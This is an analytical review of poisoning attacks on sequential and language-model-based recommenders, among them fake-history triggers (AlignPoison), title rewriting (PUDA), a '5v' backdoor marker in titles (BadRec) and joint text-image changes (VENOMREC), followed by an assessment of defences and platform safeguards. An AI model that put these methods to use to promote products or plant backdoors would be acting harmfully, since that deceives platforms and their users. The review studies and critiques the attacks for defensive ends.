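A generative recommender predicts the next item's code one token at a time, using beam search to keep only the few most likely beginnings at each step. Once it drops a beginning, it cannot recommend any item whose code starts that way. For example, the first token might be gaming with probability 0.5, audio with 0.3 and cosmetics with 0.2. If the gaming probability is split evenly among five products and the audio probability among three, each of these products has a probability of 0.1. If a face cream takes nine-tenths of the cosmetics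 probability, it has a probability of 0.18 and is the most likely product. A search that keeps two beginnings still cannot recommend it, because it drops cosmetics at the first step.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, measured this loss in TIGER, an early recommender of this type. Of the true next items that a separate model ranked in its top ten, only 29.9% were still available to TIGER after the last content token. An attacker's target can be lost in the same way, since the rest of its code matters only if its first token survives. But a fake history that makes cosmetics more likely after a console helps every token sequence that starts with cosmetics, including the target's. It isn't obvious whether these effects make poisoning easier or harder overall.

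The codes can also change when item descriptions are reordered. Wang and Li rearranged the information in each description without adding or removing a word, and on average 38.4% of items got a different code. The share ranged from 14.0% to 73.5%, depending on the dataset and how they built the codes. A seller might therefore be able to change a product's code without changing any facts in its description, although Wang and Li didn't test this as an attack.

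### A popular item before the target

AlignPoison, the attack by Zhang, Duan and colleagues, only adds fake user histories and doesn't change item descriptions. Its main target is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads and produces item codes instead of product names. The attacker can see the catalogue and ask for recommendations, but doesn't know the codes, the model's parameters or any real user's history.

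Each fake history ends with a popular item, the trigger, followed by the target. The experiments pair triggers from the 20 most popular items with targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue.

The main measure is lift, the percentage-point rise in the target's top-ten hit rate from the clean model to the poisoned one. The table compares AlignPoison with two simpler attacks that use random items.

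| Dataset | Fake histories | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, target | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

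On industrial products with 1% fake histories, adding the trigger raised the lift from 0.1 to 43.3 points. But every test history ends with the trigger, and the attack without a trigger never trains the model to predict the target after it. That attack might still promote the target in other situations.

Counting transitions makes the size of the effect less surprising. On industrial products, 1% of the training data is probably about 370 fake histories, or 18 for each of 20 pairs. If the trigger appears 400 times in real histories, the target would follow it in about 4% of cases. In a catalogue of about 3,700 items, the average item would follow it in 0.03% of cases. Even a table that counted which item follows which would probably recommend the target, so neither item codes nor beam search is needed to explain the effect.

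### Choosing the items before the trigger

AlignPoison's own contribution is to choose the one or two items that come before the trigger. The attacker submits each candidate prefix $Q$ to the clean recommender and notes the trigger's rank $r(Q)$ in the resulting list, discarding the prefix if the trigger isn't there. A high rank suggests that the trigger naturally follows the prefix. The attacker also estimates how common the prefix is from how often its items appear in recommendation lists. The score and the share of the budget that each prefix receives are

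$$U(Q) = \phi(r(Q))^{w_r}\ \widehat{\mathrm{pop}}(Q)^{w_p}, \qquad \pi(Q) = \frac{e^{U(Q)/\alpha}}{\sum_{Q'} e^{U(Q')/\alpha}}$$

where $\phi$ falls as the rank gets worse, $\widehat{\mathrm{pop}}$ is the geometric mean of the items' estimated exposure, and $w_r$ and $w_p$ are weights. Multiplying the two parts favours prefixes that do reasonably well on both. With equal weights, values of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09.

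The second formula is a Gibbs distribution, which maximises the average score plus $\alpha$ times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads the budget. For three prefixes with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, $\alpha = 0.5$ divides 100 fake histories into roughly 54, 30 and 16. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the highest-scoring prefix gets 95 of them. Zhang, Duan and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best on office products.

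The formula as printed probably leaves out a step. The exposure estimates are shares that add up to 1 across all items, so a typical one is far below 0.01. If $\phi$ is at most 1 and $w_p$ is 1, most scores are just as small, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the budget would be spread almost evenly regardless of the scores. Since the results did change with $\alpha$, the code may rescale the scores.

Both parts of the score, rank and exposure, seem to matter. On office products with 0.5% fake histories, the lift in the top three was 16.6 points for the full score, 11.2 for rank alone and 4.8 for exposure alone. Random prefixes reached 10.0, so choosing prefixes by exposure alone was worse than choosing them at random. With 1% fake histories, random prefixes did as well as AlignPoison on office products, and choosing prefixes by score mainly helped on the other two datasets.

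The attack doesn't need many queries. On short videos, limiting it to 100 queries still gave a lift of 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 for the full search. Replacing the victim's language model with a different one of similar size lowered the lift to 18.7.

The smaller differences between attacks may be unreliable. On industrial products, all 20 figures for two comparison attacks are multiples of 1/75, which suggests that at least some tests used only about 75 histories. If so, AlignPoison's nine-point lead over random prefixes with 1% fake histories is a difference of about seven histories. The same two comparison attacks also have identical results at all five list lengths with 1% fake histories, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. These problems are much too small to explain the difference between using a trigger and not using one.

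### A large effect on a few people

An attack that works only when a user's history ends with a particular product has little effect on averages across all users. If 1% of users have histories ending with that trigger, raising the target's hit rate by 36.7 percentage points for them raises the overall hit rate for the target by only 0.37 points, assuming nothing changes for other users.

The same applies to the recommender's accuracy. On industrial products, the clean model's top ten included the true next item 8% of the time. Even if the attack ruined every correct recommendation for the affected 1%, overall accuracy would fall only to 7.92%. In the experiment, accuracy on histories that didn't end with a trigger did not fall: it was 10% with 0.5% fake histories and 9% with 1%. The figures for the other two datasets are too coarse to rule out a loss.

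These tests don't establish that the effect is limited to the trigger. Zhang, Duan and colleagues measured success on test histories that contained the trigger, with everything after it removed. They also set aside histories without the trigger but report no target hit rates for them, and they acknowledge that the target may have gained exposure there too. They didn't test users who bought something else after the trigger. If the model still recommends the target two purchases later, the attack reaches more people but is easier to notice in the averages.

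### When the history is text

When a recommender uses a language model directly, the model's prompt contains an instruction and the titles of the user's past items. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe PUDA, an attack for when the attacker knows neither the model nor the instruction. It combines a rewritten title for the target item with fake user histories.

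PUDA first uses another language model to generate guesses at the hidden instruction from examples of histories and next items. It tests the guesses, combines and rewords the best ones, and repeats this until they stop improving. The attacker then trains a surrogate model with the best guess, using 20% of the real interactions plus some altered histories labelled with the victim's recommendations. In the experiments, the surrogate has one billion parameters and the victim has three billion.

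Next, a language model rewrites the target's title in the style of popular or frequently recommended products. In the printed example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" becomes "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". Word overlap is the number of words the old and new titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. PUDA is supposed to keep it at 0.7 or more on this dataset, but by a simple count the overlap in the example is 5 out of 11, or about 0.45. This may be because the procedure can return a title below the limit if it runs out of attempts.

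PUDA starts each fake history with a popular item. At each step, it considers the surrogate's recommendations, the targets and some very popular items, and adds whichever makes the history's text most similar to the average real history. This keeps the histories plausible, but the rule as printed doesn't favor the targets, so they may not appear in the histories.

With fake users equal to 2% of real ones, PUDA raised the targets' HR@10 on Beauty from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe as a 3.9-fold improvement. If these rates applied to all 40,226 users, about 805 fake accounts would raise the number of people who saw the target from four to 16. On Goodreads, a dataset of book reviews, HR@10 stayed at zero. HR@50 rose from zero to 0.0657%, but an attack that only added punctuation to the title did equally well. On Steam, HR@10 rose from zero to 0.0105%, which is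 probably a single hit.

The only evidence for stealth is the similarity between the old and new titles. The attack was not tested against detectors of fake accounts or against a recommender that ignores text.

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) describes another attack on text-based recommenders, called BadRec. It inserts a marker such as "5v" into some product titles and adds fake users who choose those products. After training on data in which 1% of the examples are of this kind, the model should prefer any product with the marker in its title. On ML-1M, the model chose the marked film 96% to 100% of the time. However, the test puts the marker on a film already listed as a candidate in the prompt, so the attack doesn't have to get an obscure film from the full catalogue into that list, which may be the harder part.

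Attackers can also interfere with text-based systems without retraining them. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary and di Noia (2025) promoted and demoted films by changing a few words in the descriptions that a recommender looks up. *CheatAgent* (2025) covers attacks that make recommendations worse instead of promoting a product. The comparison attack closest to profile pollution inserts random changes into users' histories. It barely changed the meaning of the prompt, and it lowered the hit rate of P5, an early language-model recommender, only from 0.306 to 0.294.

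### Changing words and images together

Some recommenders process product images as well as text. If an attacker changes only one, the other may keep the model's representation of the product roughly correct. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes both together. Its attacker controls 0.1% of user accounts and can alter those users' histories and the reviews and images they post.

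VENOMREC averages the representations of popular products in the target's category and tries to move the target towards that average. It uses a public model to find which words and parts of the image most affect each other. It changes those parts of the image, then the words, and repeats the search before the next round. For a face cream, this would make the model's combined representation of the text and image more like that of a bestselling cosmetic.

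The main model attacked is VIP5, which is built on a small language model. On the Clothing dataset, the full attack used about 39 compromised accounts to put an unpopular target item in the top 20 for 71.7% of users and in the top ten for 26.0%. Altering only the histories put the item in the top 20 for 26.7% of users. Adding uncoordinated changes to images and text raised this to 56.2%, and coordinating the changes produced the rest of the gain.

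In Guan and colleagues' tests with a larger language model on the Toys dataset, adding the target at random positions in histories put it in the top 20 for 95.4% of users, compared with 96.5% for VENOMREC. This contradicts their argument that attacks on histories alone have limited influence on these systems. With the smaller model, the same attack reached only 6.2%, so how well an attack works can depend as much on the system attacked as on the attack's design.

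The image changes may also be hard to reproduce on a real site. VENOMREC alters the numerical features that a model extracts from an image, and an attacker would still need to find a picture that produces the altered features.

The results of the stealth tests are mixed. The altered text overlaps heavily with the original, scoring 89 to 92 out of 100. A second measure, which Guan and colleagues define as the similarity between an item's text and its image, falls from 0.0306 to 0.0033 on Clothing. They present the drop as better consistency, but by their definition it means that the text and image match less well. A third measure compares the directions in which the text and image move, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. It is 0.0003 on Toys, where the attack on the smaller model is strongest.

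Guan and colleagues also tried removing users whose histories had unusual statistics. The target's top-20 rate stayed at 71.7%, but they don't report how many compromised accounts the filter caught. A filter that examines only histories can't remove the altered text and images.

### Are the newer systems more vulnerable?

Systems that read text and images give attackers more to manipulate, since a seller can promote a product by changing its title or picture. There is no good evidence that these systems, or those that generate item codes, are easier to poison with fake histories. Published success rates differ mostly because the attacks had different goals.

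| Attack | Budget | Reported success | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignPoison | 1% of histories | 52.4-point rise (industrial products) | Target in the top ten right after the trigger |
| PUDA | 2% fake users | 0.04% (Beauty) | Target in any user's top ten |
| BadRec | 1% of training examples | 96% to 100% (ML-1M) | Model picks the marked item from the listed candidates |
| VENOMREC | 0.1% of users | 26.0% (Clothing) | Target in any user's top ten |

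PUDA and BadRec both attack language models that read titles, but their success rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Each fake account in DDSP, the attack on SASRec, got the target recommended to four to six real people, whereas PUDA needed about 67 fake accounts for one additional person. This comparison doesn't support the idea that language models are easier to poison. It doesn't prove that they resist poisoning either, because PUDA's attacker knows less about the victim and the two versions of Beauty differ.

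AlignPoison may reach about as many people per fake history as DDSP, although it looks much stronger. If a trigger makes up 1% of interactions in the industrial products dataset and 1% of histories end with it, a 52.4-point lift reaches about 40 of the roughly 7,700 users. With 18 fake histories per target, that is about two people per fake history. For the most popular trigger, which makes up about 6% of interactions, it is about 13. DDSP's four to six people per fake history falls within this range, although the datasets and victims differ.

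Guan and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they also used VENOMREC against DiffMM, a multimodal recommender that isn't built on a language model. The table gives the share of users whose top 10 and top 20 recommendations included the target.

| Dataset | VIP5 (language model) | DiffMM |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 26.0%, 71.7% | 36.6%, 63.4% |
| Sports | 17.5%, 58.4% | 66.7%, 88.7% |
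| Toys | 62.3%, 86.7% | 71.4%, 89.6% |

The older design was more vulnerable in five of the six comparisons. But these comparisons cover only one attack, and DiffMM isn't a sequential recommender. The two models were also trained differently, so the gap may not come from the language model.

For item codes, the missing experiment is fairly simple. AlignPoison uses only the catalogue and the recommendation lists, so an attacker could run it unchanged against SASRec. Researchers could train SASRec and a code-generating model on the same data, with the same fake histories added for the same targets, and compare the targets' hit rates after the trigger and across all users. Mao and colleagues say the similar trigger in IndirectAD works through the data instead of a particular architecture, which suggests that SASRec would be vulnerable too.

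For text-based systems, researchers would also have to test the fake histories with and without the rewritten titles, because a language model uses titles, unlike SASRec. If the two models responded similarly to the histories alone, the extra risk would come from letting sellers write text that the recommender uses.

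## What can a platform do about it?

A platform can train its recommender to depend less on any one item in a user's history. It can also look for suspicious data and remove it or give it less weight. Finally, it can try to keep false interactions out of its records. These three approaches work against different attacks and have different drawbacks for real users.

### Training on blurred histories

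Yue and colleagues published two defences along with their substitution attack. Both train the model to predict the true next item from slightly wrong histories.

The simpler one, Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling, starts by finding each item's neighbours, the items whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with its own. It also includes the neighbours' neighbours. An item with no neighbours gets the most similar items available. During training, the method picks half of the items in a history and replaces each one's embedding with a random mixture from its neighbourhood:

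$$(\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n), \qquad \tilde e = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \eta_j\, e(c_j)$$

Here $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the items in the neighbourhood. A Dirichlet distribution produces non-negative random weights that add up to 1. In the earlier toy example, weights of 0.5 on the games-themed mug, 0.3 on the headset and 0.2 on the soap set change the mug's embedding from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.31). The embeddings change as the model learns, so the method recomputes the neighbourhoods every ten passes through the data.

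Yue and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for direct neighbours and 0.5 for the neighbours' neighbours. An item's average weight in the mixture is proportional to its $\alpha$, so if an item has 20 direct neighbours and 100 more distant ones, the distant ones make up 71% of the average mixture. The model then trains on something close to the average of a whole region of the catalogue. They didn't compare other values, which might work better.

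The second defence, adversarial training with mixed representations, looks for a harmful mixture instead of a random one. It represents an item by a list of weights over the whole catalogue, with 1 for the item itself and 0 for everything else. It then moves the weights in the direction that makes the true next item harder to predict:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_\eta \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)}{\lVert \nabla_\eta \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\rVert}$$

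After each step, the method sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the catalogue contains only the mug, the soap set and the face cream, and the mug starts at (1, 0, 0). If the scaled gradient is (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the step gives (0.94, 0, 0.08), which becomes (0.92, 0, 0.08) after rescaling. The method takes three steps and then trains the model on both the original and altered histories. This takes more computation than random sampling, but the mixture can include items from outside the neighbourhood.

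When the attacker tried to make recommendations worse, Dirichlet sampling reduced the change in NDCG@10 by an average of 28.5%, and adversarial training by 34.4%. The table shows results averaged over the five datasets for attacks that promoted a target.

| Model | Target's gain in NDCG@10, no defence | With Dirichlet sampling | With adversarial training | Ordinary NDCG@10 before and after adversarial training |
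|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.601, 0.576 |
| SASRec | 0.094 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.582, 0.585 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.578, 0.579 |
| Locker | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.602, 0.593 |

Adversarial training reduced NARM's accuracy by about 4% and had little effect on the accuracy of the other models. Yue and colleagues don't report the equivalent figures for Dirichlet sampling.

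Most of the attack's effect remains, though. On ML-1M, untargeted attacks still lowered NDCG@10 by 0.28 on average after adversarial training, which is about half of the undefended models' clean accuracy. The defence was also weakest for popular items, the targets that gained most from the attack. It reduced their gain by 27%, compared with 74% for the least popular third. On NARM with ML-20M, Dirichlet sampling made the attack slightly stronger, raising the target's gain from 0.047 to 0.059.

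The test also somewhat favoured the defences, because Yue and colleagues didn't redesign the attack to get around them. The attack still relied on one gradient step, which may work less well against a model trained to resist such steps. Dirichlet sampling had a further advantage because it uses the same similarity threshold as the attack, so it trains the model on the kind of substitutes the attacker is allowed to choose.

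### Protecting the latest items

Tan, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training*, concentrate protection at the end of a user's history. On Amazon reviews of video products, replacing a user's first or middle item lowered SASRec's accuracy by less than 3%, but replacing the last one lowered its hit rate by 22.9%. They argue that training makes this worse because an early item helps to predict every item after it, and so trains the model much more than the last item does.

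Their method gives each interaction a cascade score $C$, which estimates how many other training predictions it affects. An item at position $t$ in a history of length $T$ gets $1 + T - t$, plus an amount for other users who have the same item. The method then adds noise $A$ to the embeddings $S$, divided by these scores, and penalises the resulting change in the user's vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \big\lVert f(S + A/C) - f(S) \big\rVert_2$$

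In a 50-item history that shares no items with any other user's, the first item has a score of 50 and the last has a score of 1, so the last item gets 50 times as much noise. A second loss applies similar noise to the user's vector and the candidate items.

The method raised accuracy on clean data by about 15% on average for both SASRec and GRU4Rec. On the three Amazon datasets, SASRec trained this way was more accurate after an attacker had replaced the last five items than ordinary SASRec was on clean data, so robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. On Beauty, the method raised SASRec's hit rate from 0.0537 to 0.0630, while the undefended SASRec in the DDSP experiments reached 0.0770 on a Beauty dataset with about the same number of users.

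Tan and colleagues tested replacements meant to harm accuracy, not to promote a product, and they didn't alter the training data. They also didn't separately examine users whose tastes had just changed. When someone who has bought games for years buys a pram, that last purchase is useful information for the recommender. A model that has learned to stay steady when the last item changes could be slower to respond to such a purchase, even if it is more accurate for the average user.

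### Does robust training help when the training data is altered?

Adversarial training makes a model more robust to unusual inputs. But if an attacker has altered the training data, adversarial training doesn't remove the attacker's examples, so the model still learns from them.

Su and colleagues tested CREAT and three other attacks on models defended with Yue and colleagues' adversarial training. On NARM, the defense cut CREAT's HR@10 by 27%, to 0.0825. It cut Replace's HR@10 by 39% and that of SSLAttack, an adapted poisoning attack, by 45%. On BERT4Rec, it cut CREAT's HR@10 by 26% and that of the other attacks by between 45% and 56%.

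Su and colleagues take CREAT's smaller percentage losses as evidence that its changes are harder for the defence to counter, but the absolute losses suggest a simpler explanation.

| Model | Attack | HR@10 without defence (implied) | HR@10 with defence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | Replace | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| NARM | SSLAttack | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| NARM | CREAT | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.031 |
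| BERT4Rec | Replace | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| BERT4Rec | SSLAttack | 0.069 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| BERT4Rec | CREAT | 0.107 | 0.079 | 0.028 |

The defence weakened every attack by about three percentage points, and CREAT lost a smaller share mainly because it started higher. The test also provides little evidence about stealth, since adversarial training doesn't try to detect attacks.

The undefended values in the table were calculated from the reported percentages, and CREAT's values don't match any of the paper's main results. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test. For each attack, the calculated value is about 70% to 80% of the main ML-1M result, so the test may have used ML-1M with different targets or settings.

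Robust training has also had limited success against fake users. Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three defences on non-sequential recommenders, using ML-1M with 1% fake users. The defences were a detector based on principal component analysis and two forms of adversarial training, APT and PamaCF. They lowered the targets' HR@10 by between 1% and 19%. These percentages understate the benefit, because the targets already had some exposure before the attack. The largest reduction was on a recommender called BPR, where PamaCF lowered HR@10 from 0.0181 to 0.0146. HR@10 without the attack was probably about 0.0108, judging by the rise that Xie and colleagues report for a weaker version of the attack, so PamaCF removed nearly half of the attacker's gain.

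Mao and colleagues leave open whether robust training would work against IndirectAD, which uses very few fake accounts and promotes its target through a second item.

### Counting suspicious users less

*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduces the influence of users who look fake instead of removing them. It gives a language model, Llama 2, the titles in a user's history and asks how likely the user is to be a fraudster. It then trains a smaller detector whose internal representation of each user has to resemble Llama 2's, and doesn't use Llama 2's answer directly. The detector also takes as input the recommender's representations of the user's items and its predictions after each one.

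To train the detector, LoRec needs examples of fake users, so it generates some with the bandwagon attack, which pairs the target with popular items. It labels everyone in the real data as genuine, although some of them may be fake. The detector gives each user $u$ a score $p_u$, and LoRec repeatedly compares that score with the average $\bar p$:

$$\xi_u \leftarrow \begin{cases} \xi_u - 1 & \text{if } p_u > \bar p \\ \xi_u + \dfrac{\text{number of users above } \bar p}{\text{number of users at or below } \bar p} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad w_u = \frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\xi_0)}$$

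The weight $w_u$ multiplies the user's training loss, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and $\xi_0$ is the starting value of $\xi_u$. Suppose $\xi_0$ is 2 and 200 of 1,000 users score above the average each time. If a user scores above it five times in a row, $\xi_u$ falls to −3, which gives a weight of 0.05. If a user scores above it once and below it four times, $\xi_u$ returns to 2 and the weight to 1. An occasional mistake therefore does little harm, but a genuine user with unusual tastes may score above the average every time.

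Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested LoRec on SASRec with 1% fake users and five very unpopular targets. The table gives the percentage of real users who had a given target in their top 50, averaged over the five targets. This was zero before the attacks. "DP" is the 2021 attack on deep-learning recommenders, and the adversarial training is Yue and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | LoRec |
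|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Random | 0.889 | 0.962 | 0.068 |
| Games | Bandwagon | 0.904 | 1.170 | 0.105 |
| Games | DP | 0.458 | 0.336 | 0.103 |
| Arts | Random | 5.646 | 3.520 | 0.576 |
| Arts | Bandwagon | 4.078 | 4.659 | 0.436 |
| Arts | DP | 1.978 | 1.886 | 0.440 |
| MIND (news) | Random | 0.215 | 0.141 | 0.005 |
| MIND (news) | Bandwagon | 0.259 | 0.319 | 0.012 |
| MIND (news) | DP | 0.099 | 0.127 | 0.004 |

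LoRec removed between 78% and 98% of the target's exposure, far more than any other defence in the paper. Adversarial training increased the target's exposure in five of the nine cases, although results on Arts varied so much between runs that the increase there may be noise. LoRec barely changed ordinary accuracy on MIND, the only dataset for which the paper reports it.

The bandwagon results are the least surprising because the detector trained on that attack. DP is a better test, and LoRec reduced its effect by a smaller 78% on Games and Arts. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) credits the language model's general knowledge with helping such defences recognise unfamiliar attacks. That knowledge isn't enough by itself, since a version that used only the language model's view of each user reduced DP's effect by 30% on Games and 60% on Arts.

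LoRec does not report how many genuine users had their weight reduced in its experiments. The attackers in those experiments also didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could run the same language model and keep only the fake histories that it rates as likely to be genuine.

### Why altered real histories are harder

LoRec's tests use fake accounts, whose entire history the attacker creates. A polluted history in the Beauty dataset may contain eight genuine purchases out of nine, so a detector that scores each user as a whole has much less evidence of an attack.

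Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that the weighting rule reduces fake users' weights on average as long as fake users score above the average more often than real users do. By the same calculation, if altered histories score above the average exactly as often as clean ones, their weights don't change on average. Even a detector that did recognise altered histories would discard useful data. Against CREAT, giving every altered history zero weight would remove a tenth of the training histories to get rid of one or two items in each.

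It would be better to find the altered items themselves. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, do this for recommenders built on language models. Their method, RETURN, cleans a user's history just before the recommender reads it. It counts how often pairs of items appear a certain number of places apart in other users' histories, then gives each item in the user's history a score:

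$$A_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{n_{|i-j|}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_z n_{|i-j|}(x_i, z)}$$

Here $n_g(a,b)$ is the number of times items $a$ and $b$ appear $g$ places apart. For example, a history might contain a console, a face cream and a controller, in that order. If the face cream has 400 adjacent pairings in other histories, two with the console and one with the controller, its score is 2/400 + 1/400 = 0.0075. If the console and the controller appear two places apart 150 times, out of 900 such pairings for the console, that term alone brings the console's score to at least 150/900 ≈ 0.167. The face cream's score is much lower, so it looks like the intruder.

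RETURN deletes suspicious items with a score of zero and replaces other suspicious items with ones that fit the rest of the history. Because the number of false items is unknown, it makes ten cleaned versions, each with a random number of changes, and takes a vote among their recommendations. This is meant to limit the harm from cleaning too much or too little. Ning, Fan and Li tested RETURN against CheatAgent, which inserted up to three items to make recommendations worse, and report that RETURN substantially reduced the damage.

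The scores depend on the reference data being clean. In the experiments, RETURN took its counts from the recommender's own training data, which the attacker hadn't touched. After an attack like CREAT, that data would include thousands of histories containing the target, which would make the target look more normal.

A genuine purchase can also score low. An average Beauty product has at most 34 adjacent pairings, so it has never appeared next to most of the catalogue. RETURN picks the lowest-scoring items to change even when nobody has tampered with the history, and these could include the first purchase in a new area of interest.

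Along with their BadRec attack, Ning and colleagues propose P-Scanner, a defence against attacks on product text. A second language model generates many kinds of poisoned titles to train the scanner, which then removes suspicious products from the list of candidates before the list reaches the recommender. P-Scanner doesn't examine users' histories, so it can't replace a defence against fake accounts. If it removes an honest seller's product by mistake, that product can't be recommended at all.

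### Keeping false interactions out

The safeguards in this part follow from how the attacks work. The figures are rough calculations, not results from experiments.

Stronger account security would make it harder to replace items in a user's history, since that usually requires control of the account or the platform's records. It wouldn't stop the forged clicks in the YouTube and Amazon demonstrations, where the attacker never logged in as the victim. A service can counter forged clicks by requiring each request to carry a secret code found only in its own pages. Malware on the user's device could still get around this by acting from inside the real pages.

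A platform can also check that an interaction really happened, for instance by training only on paid orders or on videos that someone watched for a minimum time. DDSP's 224 fake accounts on Beauty would have to make about 2,000 purchases. At $20 each, these would cost $40,000, less whatever the attacker gets back through returns or sales of its own product. But purchases are much rarer than clicks, and a new visitor may not have bought anything yet.

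Another option is to limit how much a product's new interactions can count. If a product had $n_{\text{old}}$ interactions before this week and gained $n_{\text{new}}$, the platform could give each new one a weight of

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

so that the product's total could at most double in a week. For an average Beauty product, CREAT's 2,236 additions would then count as 17. But a genuine hit would face the same limit and would need about eight weeks to reach its true total. A patient attacker could also spread the additions over those eight weeks. New products would need a minimum allowance, or they could never start, and an allowance of 20 interactions would let through all of AlignPoison's 18 or so fake histories for one target.

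The platform could instead keep a model trained on older data and compare it with the new one. In the DDSP experiment on Beauty, the number of users with the target in their top ten rose from about two to about 960, which would be easy to notice. The comparison has to cover many users, because retraining alone changes individual lists. Items that had become popular without an attack would also stand out, so someone would have to review the results. If the platform kept using the older model in the meantime, everyone would get slightly outdated recommendations.

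The last two safeguards don't help when the attacker alters a user's history but not the model, because the new and old models would both receive the same false item as input.

### What should happen after an alarm?

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If an attacker has altered 1,000 of a million histories, a detector that catches half of the altered ones and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag about 20 clean histories for every altered one it catches.

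Suspending all those accounts would do more harm than many attacks. Lowering their weight in training is much milder, because the account holders can still use the service and still get recommendations based on their histories. But the model learns less from them. If the detector often flags people with minority tastes, recommendations could gradually get worse for that group while overall accuracy barely changes.

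With profile pollution, a correctly flagged account still belongs to a real customer who may have done nothing wrong, so the platform would ideally keep the account and remove only the false entries. To find those entries, it could record where each interaction came from, such as the device, page and login session. If 600 customers' histories all gained the same face cream through requests from one outside website, the platform could delete only those entries and retrain the model.
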